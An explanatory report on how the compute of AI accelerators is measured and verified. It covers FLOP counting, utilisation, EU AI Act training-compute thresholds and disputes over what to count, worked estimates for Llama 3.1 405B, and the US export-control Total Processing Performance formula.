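# Measuring and verifying the compute of AI accelerators in use

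## AI accelerators and what it means to measure their compute

An AI accelerator is a computer chip built to run the arithmetic of neural networks quickly, together with its memory and the board that carries both. Graphics processing units (GPUs), which Nvidia and AMD sell, are the best-known kind. Google designs its own accelerator, the tensor processing unit (TPU). Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of these devices at once. "Compute" means the work the devices do or could do. Measuring compute means quantifying that work, and verifying it means checking a figure that somebody else has reported.

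Some government rules depend on these numbers. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on the makers of models trained with more than a set number of operations. The United States restricts exports of chips whose performance exceeds a set level. Researchers have also proposed treaties under which states would check what goes on in each other's data centres.

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists whose views are not necessarily the UN's, gives several reasons to focus on compute rather than other ingredients of AI. The most advanced models need enormous amounts of it. The hardware takes up space, so outsiders can find it, and a government can withhold it, which is hard to do with an algorithm. Few companies make the hardware, and one manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. *Verifying International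 Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares compute with the alternatives and reaches a similar view. Datasets and algorithms have a small physical footprint, and although electricity has a large one, everybody uses it, so inspecting its use would intrude on many activities unrelated to AI.

The UN board also says that compute is quantifiable, but its examples, which are operations per second, memory and the connections between devices, describe what hardware can do. Measuring what it actually did is harder. According to Baker and colleagues, a core problem is that nobody has a simple way to deduce a chip's rate of computation, even with sensors attached.

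### From chip to data centre

The chip is the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic, and the accelerator is the board that holds it along with memory and other components. Several accelerators sit in a server, an enclosure that also houses ordinary processors and networking parts. Racks of connected servers make up a cluster. A data centre houses one or more clusters and supplies them with power and cooling. An inspector who has found a data centre therefore still has to count its clusters, and Baker and colleagues treat an undeclared cluster inside a known facility as a separate problem from a standalone one elsewhere.

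These categories have no sharp boundaries. Baker and colleagues count chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them, a usage they admit is unconventional. They also estimate that 100 high-end gaming GPUs match 33 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators in peak 8-bit arithmetic. A rule that covered tens of AI chips would therefore have to cover gaming hardware too, which is one reason they limit their proposals to activity on thousands of high-end chips over several months.

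### Counting operations

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for fractions and very large or small values. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures how fast it is done. Much writing uses "FLOPs" and "FLOPS" for either, so readers have to work out the meaning from context.

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is matrix multiplication, which is easy to count. Take a matrix with two rows, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), and multiply it by one with three rows, (7, 8), (9, 10) and (11, 12). The top-left entry of the result is 1×7 + 2×9 + 3×11 = 58. That takes three multiplications and, if the running total starts at zero, three additions. The result has four entries, so the whole job takes 4 × 6 = 24 operations. In general, multiplying an M-by-K matrix by a K-by-N matrix takes

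2 × M × K × N operations.

The convention counts the addition to zero because chips usually multiply and add in a single step. Leaving it out would give 20 operations, but the difference is negligible once K is in the thousands.

In a language model, M is typically the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) that the chip processes together, and the K-by-N matrix holds weights, the numbers the model learned in training. With 4,096 tokens and an 8,192-by-8,192 weight matrix, the formula gives about 5.5 × 10¹¹ operations. A hypothetical accelerator with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would take 0.55 milliseconds to do them at its peak speed.

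An accelerator's peak speed depends on the number format, which determines how many bits the chip uses for each number. BF16 uses 16 bits and FP8 uses 8. Halving the bits often doubles the operations per second, so one chip has several peak speeds, and a figure in FLOP/s is incomplete without the format. For this reason, Total Processing Performance, the rating in US export controls, multiplies speed by bit length. A count of total operations is also incomplete without the format, since an 8-bit multiplication and a 16-bit one each add one to the total.

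Memory bandwidth, the rate at which numbers move between memory and the arithmetic units, sets another limit. Suppose the imaginary accelerator moves 4 terabytes per second. The weight matrix above holds 67 million numbers of two bytes each, so reading it takes about 34 microseconds. With 4,096 tokens, the reading time hardly matters because the arithmetic takes 550 microseconds. With a single token, the arithmetic takes only about 0.13 microseconds but the reading still takes 34, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time even though the chip is switched on and busy.

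Both situations occur in practice. Training runs data through a model over and over and adjusts the weights after each batch, usually with many tokens at a time. Inference is the running of the finished model, and it can fall near either extreme. Utilisation expresses the difference:

MFU = operations the model requires ÷ (number of chips × peak FLOP/s × seconds).

According to Baker and colleagues, model FLOP utilisation (MFU) ranges from below 1% to around 90%, depending on the workload, hardware and software, and training commonly achieves about 50%. They distinguish it from hardware FLOP utilisation, which also counts repeated work. Training programs often discard intermediate results and recompute them later because fetching them from memory would take longer. If a model requires 10²⁵ operations and recomputing adds a third, the chips perform 1.33 × 10²⁵, and someone could honestly report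 either number for the same run.

### Capacity, use and purpose

"Compute" can mean how much work a set of chips could do (capacity), how much it has done (use), or what the work was (purpose). A hypothetical cluster shows how much these can differ.

Suppose a cluster has 10,000 accelerators, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in BF16. Its capacity is 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, so over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, it could do at most 7.8 × 10²⁵ operations in that format. An inspector can calculate this limit from a chip count and a data sheet, but it doesn't show whether the accelerators were ever switched on.

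If electricity meters also show that the chips were active 80% of the time, the inspector can calculate that they ran for 17.3 million chip-hours, the unit in which cloud companies bill. To convert chip-hours into operations, the inspector needs the utilisation, which the meters do not directly measure. The same meter readings are consistent with 6.2 × 10²⁴ operations at 10% utilisation and 3.1 × 10²⁵ at 50%.

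Suppose good logs establish that utilisation was 40%, which makes the total 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The operator might have used them to train one large model, to train twenty-five models at 10²⁴ operations each, to answer customers' questions for three months, or to run non-AI work such as weather simulation. A rule covering models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would apply only to the single large model. That model's total could still differ from the cluster's, because part of its training may have taken place on another cluster.

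The number of operations also doesn't determine how many accelerators the operator used. Someone who knows only that the operator did 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days can calculate an average of 3.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which requires at least 3,200 such accelerators. But the operator could also have used 6,400 at half their peak speed or, as it actually did, 10,000 at about a third. Someone who knows only the purpose of the computation, such as training a language model, can't work out the number of operations or the number of accelerators.

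The three quantities constrain one another, so checkers can test whether an operator's declarations are consistent. If the declared use exceeds the capacity, the declaration is false, the operator has more chips than it admitted, or it used a narrower number format. If the declared use is far below what the active chip-hours suggest, the gap needs an explanation, though the true one may well be low utilisation.

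### Who needs which figure

A regulator applying a training compute threshold needs to know how many operations were used to train a particular model. The size of the developer's cluster is at most a rough indication of this. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* presents training compute as a proxy for what a model can do, and a threshold as a trigger for closer scrutiny such as reporting and evaluations. On that view, a rough count is good enough for most models, and precision matters for those near the threshold.

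An export-control agency has to rate a chip before anyone has used it, so it needs a measure of each chip's capacity. It may eventually want to know how chips are used as well. Baker and colleagues suggest that if states could verify the use of exported chips, American companies might be able to sell to countries that now face sweeping bans, without undermining the bans' security aims.

The evidence a treaty inspector needs depends on what the treaty restricts. If the parties agree to cap the computing power each may own, the inspector needs declarations of ownership and some assurance that they omit no large clusters. Baker and colleagues point out that nobody then has to look at what the chips are doing. If the parties instead forbid some kind of large-scale training, the inspector must show that no such training took place. To do that, the inspector must know about all the large clusters,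 account for the work done on them, and check that the work was what the operator declared, at least for the chips used in AI development.

Verifying how accelerators are used also requires revealing more sensitive information than verifying who owns them. In the scheme of Baker and colleagues, a declaration of use would include model weights, training code and data, which are an AI company's most valuable property, whereas a declaration of ownership mostly describes buildings and equipment. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were. The UN Scientific Advisory Board, however, warns that even location and capacity can reveal strategic information.

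A cloud customer's auditor has a narrower job. If the customer rents chips, the auditor checks whether the provider delivered the capacity on the invoice. The usual billing unit, the GPU-hour, is a poor measure of that capacity. Friedman complains in *The Compute Market Is Building in the Wrong Order*, a newsletter commentary on compute trading, that the unit leaves out utilisation, memory bandwidth and the links between chips, and that price data often combine hours on different GPU models. If the customer pays for answers from a hosted model, the auditor checks whether the provider ran the advertised model or a cheaper one. Baker and colleagues note that checking the declared work is enough for this, so the auditor does not need to account for the provider's other chips.

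### The case for an accounting standard

CSET, a technology-policy research centre at Georgetown University, argues that organisations should account for compute in a common way, as they do for money. Its model is GAAP, the Generally Accepted Accounting Principles of American financial reporting. A company with accounts at several banks can still produce one set of books, which an investor can compare with another company's. Compute records are harder to compare because Amazon, Google and Microsoft each provide their own tracking tools to cloud customers, large AI companies build others in-house, and record-keeping can differ even between divisions of one firm.

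CSET's two main reasons for a standard are that it would help organisations manage their compute budgets and make oversight possible. With a standard, it says, a small company could combine reports from several cloud providers without inventing its own method. Researchers could trace energy use to its source, which is difficult while developers report only the final training run. Policymakers could see who has access to compute and who lacks it. Because larger models can show abilities that smaller ones lack, consistent measurement would also let organisations match their safeguards to a system's scale.

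The comparison with money is helpful, but compute is harder to measure because it has no universally accepted unit like the dollar. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) also calls for a measurable unit with clear monitoring rules. Friedman proposes a unit based on a weighted index of arithmetic speed, memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and energy efficiency, measured against a fixed reference machine. This might serve buyers well, but it would not suit a regulator with a training threshold, since the index rates capacity and the threshold concerns operations performed. Compute can also be harder to confirm independently. An auditor can ask the bank for a company's balance, and perhaps a cloud provider for a customer's chip-hours, but a developer that owns its data centres has no such outside party to ask.

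CSET addressed its call to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the engineers' association IEEE. As of October 2026, neither NIST nor ISO appears to have issued such a standard, and IEEE's position is unclear. ISO and its sister body IEC have two related documents. ISO/IEC (2025) surveys the environmental aspects of AI systems, including resource utilisation, and potential metrics. ISO/IEC's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (2026) helps developers train more efficiently and compare training strategies, but does not tell them how to report total compute. At NIST, a consortium has six task groups on AI measurement and evaluation. A bill text from the House Science Committee (2026) would have NIST study how to measure the energy and water that data centres use, including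 for training and inference. That would produce better electricity figures, but the number of operations cannot be deduced from them.

The Frontier Model Forum, a body of major AI companies, published guidelines for compute accounting in 2024. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, published in February 2025, describes them as the only openly available guidelines known at the time, says they represent industry interests, and proposes its own principles. Under these principles, developers would count all the compute a project uses, except compute that went into existing open resources or into work done only to reduce risks to society, and would itemise the result. Most of the principles concern which operations belong in the total, which a meter cannot determine.

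## Counting the compute used to train a model

A developer must decide which operations to count before it can tell whether a training compute threshold applies to its model. The final training run clearly counts, but it is less clear whether to include failed runs, experiments on smaller models, the generation of training text by other models, and ongoing testing. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) gives detailed rules. The guidelines are not binding, because only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

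### Thresholds in the EU and the United States

The European Commission generally treats a model as "general-purpose", and so subject to this part of the EU AI Act, if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk". The Commission's *General FAQ* lists the extra duties that follow, including evaluating the model, reducing its risks, reporting serious incidents and keeping it secure.

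The 10²³ figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose, even if its training took 10²⁴ operations. The 10²⁵ figure creates a legal presumption, which a developer can try to rebut by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations.

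The Commission chose 10²³ because that is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters (the weights that a model learns) on a large amount of data. Its annex gives totals for eight unnamed models, ranging from 7.5 × 10²² to 6.5 × 10²³. The model with the most parameters, 3.8 billion, has the lowest total because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens of text, while the model with the fewest, 600 million, has a higher total because it was trained on 36 trillion.

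A company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit is about 1.3 × 10²⁵. If the company doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the limit is a third of the relevant threshold: 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. The European Commission made the limit relative because further training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model is bigger. If the number of parameters stays the same, a third of the compute is enough to train on about a third as many tokens as the original developer used. The Commission thinks few modifications currently reach that level.

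A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the 10²⁵ threshold, or of learning that it will. Companies reserve chips well in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total compute before they start pre-training, the long first phase of training on a large body of data. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold has to keep tracking the total, because any later training it does, even after release, counts towards the same model.

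*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the European Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The amendments to the AI Act that came into force a week earlier did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. The guidelines also seem unchanged, since the Commission's page for them listed no amendment in May 2026. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on the subject to 18 July 2026, but this is probably an error, since the originals came out on 18 July 2025.

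The 10²⁵ threshold may change. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), recommends raising it to 10²⁶ because the current level captures too many models, including older ones that probably pose no systemic risk. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments wanted one and tens of models were likely to pass 10²⁵ within months.

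American states have set higher thresholds. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which the governor signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning. New York's legislature used the same figure, together with a cost threshold, in the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025. The state then negotiated amendments, so the final law may differ from the text passed in June.

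### What the Commission counts

The annex defines training compute differently for the two thresholds. For the 10²³ threshold, a developer counts only the operations that directly contribute to updating the model's parameters. For the 10²⁵ threshold, the count is cumulative and generally includes everything that contributed to the model's capabilities, such as fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset) and generating synthetic data (training material produced by a model).

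Synthetic data can add a lot of compute to the count because developers may generate far more than they use. In the European Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten. It must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to find the ten. Generating a token takes roughly 2 operations per parameter, and training on one takes roughly 6. If a model generates the samples and then trains once on the best tenth, generation takes (2 × 100) ÷ (6 × 10), or about 3.3 times as much compute as training. If the developer counted only the ten samples it kept, generation would add only about a third to the training compute.

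Earlier models can count too. A developer that merges the weights of several models, or starts training from the weights of an existing one, adds the compute that went into training them. On the other hand, it may leave out:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible;
- evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), which only diagnose the model;
- exploratory research and failed experiments that help only through what people learn from them;
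- training a "teacher" model whose outputs the new model learns to imitate, a technique called distillation;
- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's answers during training;
- recomputing activations, the intermediate results that a training program throws away to save memory.

The exclusion for recomputed activations is easier to defend than the one for public synthetic data. Recomputing an activation gives the same number as storing it, so it can't make the model more capable. The Commission excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell that data from other public data. That makes sense for a developer that collects text from the web, but one that generated the data itself knows where it came from. On a literal reading, such a developer could publish its synthetic data and leave the compute used to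 generate it out of its total.

The compute used to train earlier models is also counted inconsistently. If a new model starts from an earlier model's weights, the developer counts the compute used to train the earlier model. If the new model is instead trained on the earlier model's outputs, the developer counts at most the compute used to produce those outputs, even though the new model may have benefited greatly from the earlier one in both cases.

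### Disputes over teacher models and abandoned runs

The industry's own rules are narrower in some respects. Like the Commission, the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute recommends counting every operation equally, whatever its number format. According to *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, the Forum also recommends counting only end-to-end training, excluding recomputation and discarded branches, and letting the calculation vary with context. The paper objects that developers could use this latitude to hide substantial parts of their work from regulators. It instead starts from the whole project, defining development to include data curation and testing, and treats companies in a formal partnership as a single developer to stop them splitting a project to stay under a threshold.

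Perhaps the most consequential disagreement is over whether to count the compute used to train a teacher model. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and then spends 5 × 10²⁴ on a smaller student that learns from it. Under the Commission's annex, the student's total is 5 × 10²⁴ plus the operations used to run the teacher to produce private training data, so the total could easily be below 10²⁵. If the company had to count everything the project used, the total would be at least 3.5 × 10²⁵. The project-wide rule exempts existing open resources, so a company could use an openly available teacher without counting the teacher's training compute.

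There are good reasons to leave the teacher's compute out of the student's total. If a company uses one teacher to train ten students, the same operations would be counted ten times. A small student usually can't do everything its teacher can, so including the teacher's compute would overstate the student's capabilities. And if the teacher is itself on the EU market, its developer already has duties for it. This last reason is weaker if the developer never releases the teacher, although the Commission treats some internal uses as placing a model on the market.

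If the teacher is left out, however, a student's training compute will understate its abilities when it got many of them from the teacher. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* names distillation, synthetic data, reward models and reasoning training as methods that can use a lot of compute and improve a model considerably, yet are often not covered by the rules. The total doesn't describe the student well with or without the teacher's compute, but reporting the teacher on a separate line would at least let a regulator see that there was one and how large it was.

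Abandoned runs raise a similar problem. When a training run goes wrong after several weeks, the developer typically restarts from an earlier saved copy of the weights. Nothing from the abandoned branch survives in the finished model. If the branch counted, two identical models could have different totals just because one developer had more hardware failures. This is the best argument for the Forum's position. The Commission's annex doesn't mention abandoned branches, but its exclusion of compute that helps only through human learning seems to cover them.

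The argument is much weaker when the developer creates the branches on purpose. Suppose it uses 5 × 10²⁴ operations to train a model, makes eight copies, trains each copy differently with another 10²⁴, and keeps the best. Counting only the branch it kept gives 6 × 10²⁴ operations, while counting all eight gives 1.3 × 10²⁵. The Commission's reason for counting all 100 samples applies here too, because the developer needed eight branches to find the best one. A fair rule might exclude branches that ended by accident and include those that were part of a search, but it would be hard to apply because the chips do the same kind of work in both cases and the developer decides how to describe it.

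Erben and colleagues instead count a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state. They illustrate this with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which learned by playing against itself. Searching for each move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, while training on the resulting move took about 10¹¹, so counting only the training step would miss more than 99% of the operations. The search counts because the games depended on the program's current skill and would have been much less useful for training a different program.

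Erben and colleagues get a different result for preference data, which developers use to teach a model what kinds of answers people like. Their example is Tülu 405B, a model from the research institute AllenAI. Several models, including an earlier version of Tülu, answer a set of prompts. Another model grades the answers, and the developers pair better answers with worse ones. The earlier version then calculates how likely it would be to produce each answer, and training uses these probabilities to steer the new version towards the better answers. Erben and colleagues point out that only the final training step updates the weights. They consider the prompts, answers and grades reusable for other models, but not the earlier version's probabilities.

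By that reasoning, the total excludes most of the compute used to prepare the data. The Commission's annex would include the compute used to generate the answers if the developer kept them private. Whether somebody could reuse a data set is a reasonable test of whether it belongs to one model in particular, but a poor test of whether it made the model more capable, which is what the Commission's general rule concerns.

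The table shows how much these choices can matter for an invented model. The figures are in units of 10²⁴ operations.

| Item | Compute | Counted by the European Commission | Counted on a project-wide basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final pre-training run | 7.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned branches | 1.5 | Probably not | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
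| Training a reward model | 0.2 | No | Yes |
| Recomputing activations | 1.2 | No | Yes |
| Red-teaming to reduce public risks | 0.1 | No | No |
| **Total counted** | | **8.5** | **11.4** |

The model falls below 10²⁵ in one column and above it in the other, even though the records are the same. *Practical Principles* recommends itemised reports. Their main advantage over a single total is that a regulator can apply its own definition to the full list, and can apply a new one later without asking every developer to redo its count.

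### Counting from the architecture

The Commission lets developers choose how to estimate the total, but they must document their assumptions, and the estimate must, in their best judgement, be accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. A notification gives the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵, although with a 30% margin the second digit doesn't mean much. If a developer reports anything between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true total could be on either side of the 10²⁵ threshold.

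One method starts from the model's design. Matrix multiplication takes 2 operations for each weight and each token, so running the data through the model once, which is called a forward pass, takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training then requires a backward pass to work out how to adjust the weights. For each weight matrix this takes two more multiplications of the same size: one finds how the error depends on the weights, and the other finds how it depends on the layer's inputs, so that the program can continue to the layer before. That makes 4 more operations per parameter per token, and 6 altogether:

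training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The token count covers every token the model processes in training, including repeats. One of the Commission's eight examples has 2.6 billion parameters and a data set of 61 billion tokens, but its developer trained it on the data 164 times. This comes to about 10 trillion training tokens and about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Counting each token only once would give less than 10²¹ operations.

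The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Many large models instead have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token passes through only a few of many groups of parameters (the "experts"). The idle experts add no computation for that token, so the formula should use the number of active parameters. For a model with 600 billion parameters, 40 billion of them active, and 15 trillion training tokens, the correct calculation is 6 × 40 billion × 15 trillion, or 3.6 × 10²⁴. Using all 600 billion would give 5.4 × 10²⁵ and wrongly put the model well above the EU threshold.

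The formula also ignores most of the work of attention, the step in which a language model relates each token to others in its context, which is the text it can take into account at once. In a standard design, this adds a fraction of roughly

context length ÷ (12 × model width),

where the width is how many numbers the model uses to represent each token inside its layers. A model with a width of 16,384 and a context of 8,192 tokens needs about 4% more operations than the formula gives. With a context of 131,072 tokens, it needs about 67% more. The Commission's annex says that the formula is safe when the number of parameters is much larger than a twelfth of the context length. It appears to have confused parameters with width. A model with a billion parameters would pass the Commission's test with a context of 100 million tokens, when attention would in fact account for nearly all the work.

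Reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve a model's reasoning, needs its own calculation. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Writing the answers takes another 2 operations per parameter per token, including tokens in answers that the developer discards. Applying the factor of 6 only to the answers used for training leaves out these operations, much as counting only AlphaGo Zero's training steps would leave out its search.

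### Counting from the hardware

The other method starts from the machines:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak FLOP/s × utilisation.

If the number of chips changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds the results. If the developer uses several kinds of chip, the Commission allows an average of their peak speeds, weighted by the number of each kind. This average works when all the chips run for the whole period at similar utilisation. Otherwise, calculating each group separately is safer.

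Utilisation is the hardest of the four inputs to establish. The developer can count its chips, take the hours from its logs and look up the peak speed for the number format used in training. But a busy chip isn't necessarily doing much arithmetic. The "GPU utilisation" figure in some monitoring tools is the share of time in which a chip was doing anything at all, and using that percentage in the formula could overstate the compute several times over.

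A developer usually calculates utilisation by measuring how many tokens the cluster processes per second, multiplying by 6 × parameters, and dividing by the cluster's peak speed. This calculation already uses the architecture formula. If the developer then puts the result into the hardware formula, the chips, seconds and peak speed cancel out, leaving 6 × parameters × tokens. The two methods agree because they are the same calculation, so their agreement is not evidence that either is right.

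GPU-hours and peak speed don't reveal utilisation, so an outsider who doesn't know how many tokens the cluster processed has to assume a typical value, as the Commission does in its own examples. For an image model trained for 200,000 GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, the Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 1.1 × 10²³ operations, just over the 10²³ threshold. At 45% utilisation, the same GPU-hours would give 9.7 × 10²², just under it.

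### Both methods applied to Llama 3.1 405B

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B is a useful test because Meta published most of the inputs when it released the model in 2024. It is a dense model with 405 billion parameters, and Meta's technical paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, says that pre-training used 15.6 trillion tokens. The architecture method gives

6 × 4.05 × 10¹¹ × 1.56 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

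Meta's model card for Llama 3.1 reports 30.84 million GPU-hours on Nvidia H100s for this model. That is 1.11 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds. An H100's peak speed in BF16 is 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, so the chips could have done at most 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations in that time. Meta's paper puts utilisation at 38–43%, and 40% is a fair middle value:

1.11 × 10¹¹ × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

The hardware figure is about 16% higher than the architecture figure. Even 38% utilisation, the low end of Meta's range, gives 4.2 × 10²⁵, which is still too high. For the two figures to match, utilisation would have to average about 34.5% over all the GPU-hours.

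Interruptions could explain much of the difference. Meta says the cluster spent a little over 90% of its time on effective training and lost the rest to failures and restarts. If the 30.84 million hours include the lost time, and Meta measured utilisation only while training was running, the hardware estimate drops by up to a tenth, to about 4.0 × 10²⁵. Counting attention would raise the architecture figure by about 4%, to roughly 3.9 × 10²⁵, since the model has a width of 16,384 and Meta used a context of 8,192 tokens for most of pre-training.

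Fine-tuning adds little to the total. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from example answers, took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, or 1% of the pre-training figure. They had to guess how many examples Meta processed at each step, but an error of a factor of five in that guess would change the total by only a few per cent.

Every estimate is around 4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations, about four times the EU threshold, so these uncertainties don't affect whether the model exceeds it. For a model trained with a quarter as much compute, they would.

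### When the two methods disagree

The gap is often wider than it is for Llama. Erben and colleagues compared architecture and hardware estimates for 23 models and found that they differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68, so a twofold gap would not be unusual. The two sets of estimates correlate closely overall, with an R² of about 0.90, but estimates for models that differ in size by factors of hundreds or thousands will correlate well even when many of them are off by half.

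Recomputation is one reason hardware counters can give a higher total than the architecture formula. Recomputing every activation amounts to an extra forward pass, so the chips perform about 8 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. A developer that takes utilisation from hardware counters, which record the operations a chip performs, will then get a total a third higher than the formula gives. Only the lower figure follows the Commission's rules. Recomputing only some of the activations makes the difference smaller. Hardware records can also include failed runs, tests and other work that the formula leaves out, which is why Erben and colleagues regard the hardware figure as a natural upper limit.

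They propose that developers report both estimates and that the regulator use their geometric mean, the square root of their product. When one estimate is 1.4 times the other, the geometric mean is about 1.18 times the lower estimate, and the higher estimate is about 1.18 times the mean. The Commission's 30% margin, applied around the mean, therefore includes both estimates. If a developer reported only the lower estimate, a 30% margin around it would exclude the higher one.

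However, the mean of the two estimates isn't necessarily more accurate than either one. With full recomputation, the architecture method gives 6 operations per parameter per token and the hardware counters show 8. The geometric mean is about 6.9, which matches neither the number the chips performed nor the number the rules require developers to count. A developer that knows why its estimates differ would do better to correct for the cause than to average them. The proposal's requirement to report both estimates is more useful, because a large gap gives the regulator a reason to ask what else the chips were doing, provided that the developer didn't derive its utilisation from the architecture formula.

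To spare developers from tracking every minor operation, Erben and colleagues also propose letting them certify that their untracked activities add up to less than 20% of the total, and report only the rest in detail. They chose 20% by rounding up the 1.18 ratio from their comparison, reasoning that anything smaller falls within the measurement error. They add that thresholds work on a scale of factors of ten, so even mistaking 2 × 10²⁵ for 4 × 10²⁵ would do no harm.

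That holds for models far above the threshold, but not for models near it. If a developer tracks 9 × 10²⁴ operations and leaves out just under 20% of the total, the real figure could be as high as 1.1 × 10²⁵. The untracked part could also be important in itself. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that about 20% of the compute for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, went on the later training that improved its reasoning. A developer that used a slightly smaller share of its compute on that stage could leave all of it out of its detailed report. The proposal lets the regulator ask for any technique it is concerned about, but the regulator would first have to know that the developer had used it.

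## Rating the performance of different kinds of chip

To rate a chip's capacity, an export-control agency needs a formula that gives comparable results for chips with different number formats, makers and purposes.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, has changed its formula for rating computer performance before. Its *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced Composite Theoretical Performance with Adjusted Peak Performance because the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the switch. For AI chips, the bureau now uses Total Processing Performance (TPP).

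### How the formula works

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the definition:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second. Each step counts as two operations, one multiplication and one addition, which is where the 2 comes from. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers in the multiplication, so a chip that multiplies 4-bit weights by 8-bit data counts as an 8-bit chip.

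Nvidia's H100 has 132 processor blocks. Each can do 2,048 multiply-accumulate steps on 16-bit numbers per clock cycle, and the clock runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. Multiplying these gives 495 MacTOPS. Doubling that gives the 989 teraFLOP/s (trillion operations per second) on Nvidia's data sheet for BF16, and the FP8 figure is twice as high:

BF16: 989 × 16 = 15,824

FP8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

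The results agree, apart from rounding, because halving the bits doubles the speed. On chips where it doesn't, the highest TPP counts, so a maker can't get a lower rating by quoting the chip's weakest format. Integer arithmetic counts the same way as floating-point.

Nvidia's data sheet also lists 1,979 teraFLOP/s for the H100 in BF16, but that figure is for "sparse" matrices, in which half the numbers are zero, and it includes operations on those zeros that the chip skips. The rule counts only dense matrices, so using the sparse figure would give a TPP of 31,664, twice the correct rating.

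### Export thresholds and performance density

Entry 3A090 of the US control list has two tiers for processors. The upper tier covers a chip with either

- a TPP of at least 4,800, or
- a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92.

The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92. Chips not designed or marketed for data centres are outside both tiers if their TPP is below 4,800. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold.

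Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. Only dies with non-planar transistors, the three-dimensional kind in advanced chips, count towards the area. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

Density matters because a buyer can combine small chips. Suppose a maker cut the H100's design into four equal chips. Each would have a TPP of about 3,960, below 4,800, but its density would still be 19.4 because its area would shrink in proportion to its TPP, so the upper tier would cover all four. The maker would have to cut the design into ten chips, with a TPP of about 1,580 each, to avoid that tier, and connecting that many small chips would reduce speed and add expense.

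A maker can also lower the density by putting less computing power on a large die. Nvidia's H20, designed for the Chinese market, does 148 teraFLOP/s in BF16, which gives it a TPP of 2,368, just under 2,400. Its density on an H100-sized die is 2.9, just under 3.2, so it fell outside both tiers.

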